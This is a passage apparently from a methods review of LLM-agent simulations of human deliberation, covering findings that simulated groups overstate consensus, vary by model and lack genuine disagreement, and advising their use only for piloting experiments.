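Other simulations have the opposite problem and produce too much agreement. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave each agent the answer a real participant had chosen before discussing a logic puzzle. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% or 96% of the simulated ones, depending on how the model ran. On a reworded version of the puzzle, 74% of the simulated groups in the model's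 reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. Simulated groups like these would make minority proposals seem much less likely to survive discussion than they are.

The result can also depend on which model plays the participants. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave five models the profiles of people from "America in One Room" and balanced briefings on the issues. The human participants' hostility towards the other party fell by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hostility rose by 0.50 among personas played by GPT-5.1, fell by more than a point with three other models and hardly changed with the fifth. The humans had also spent a weekend talking to one another, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but that can't explain why the models' results differed so much from each other. Anthis and colleagues likewise found that agents based on Claude had more influence on group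 budgets than agents based on other models.

Simulated discussions may lack real conflict even when they read well. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes transcripts in which agents are polite and justify their views well, but rarely defend incompatible positions or challenge one another's basic assumptions. A discussion of whether an AI should give political opinions would lose much of its purpose if participants did neither.

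Mixing simulated answers with a small human sample doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues tried this with human samples that overrepresented certain kinds of people. Adding the simulated answers reduced the error in 41% of their trials but increased it on average.

Simulations are still useful for preparing an experiment. An organiser could run both orders with agents to find confusing instructions, check that the software records every edit, and practise the analysis. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. This is risky for stage order because, if agents rarely change their minds, an organiser might discard the comparison in which discussion would have mattered most.
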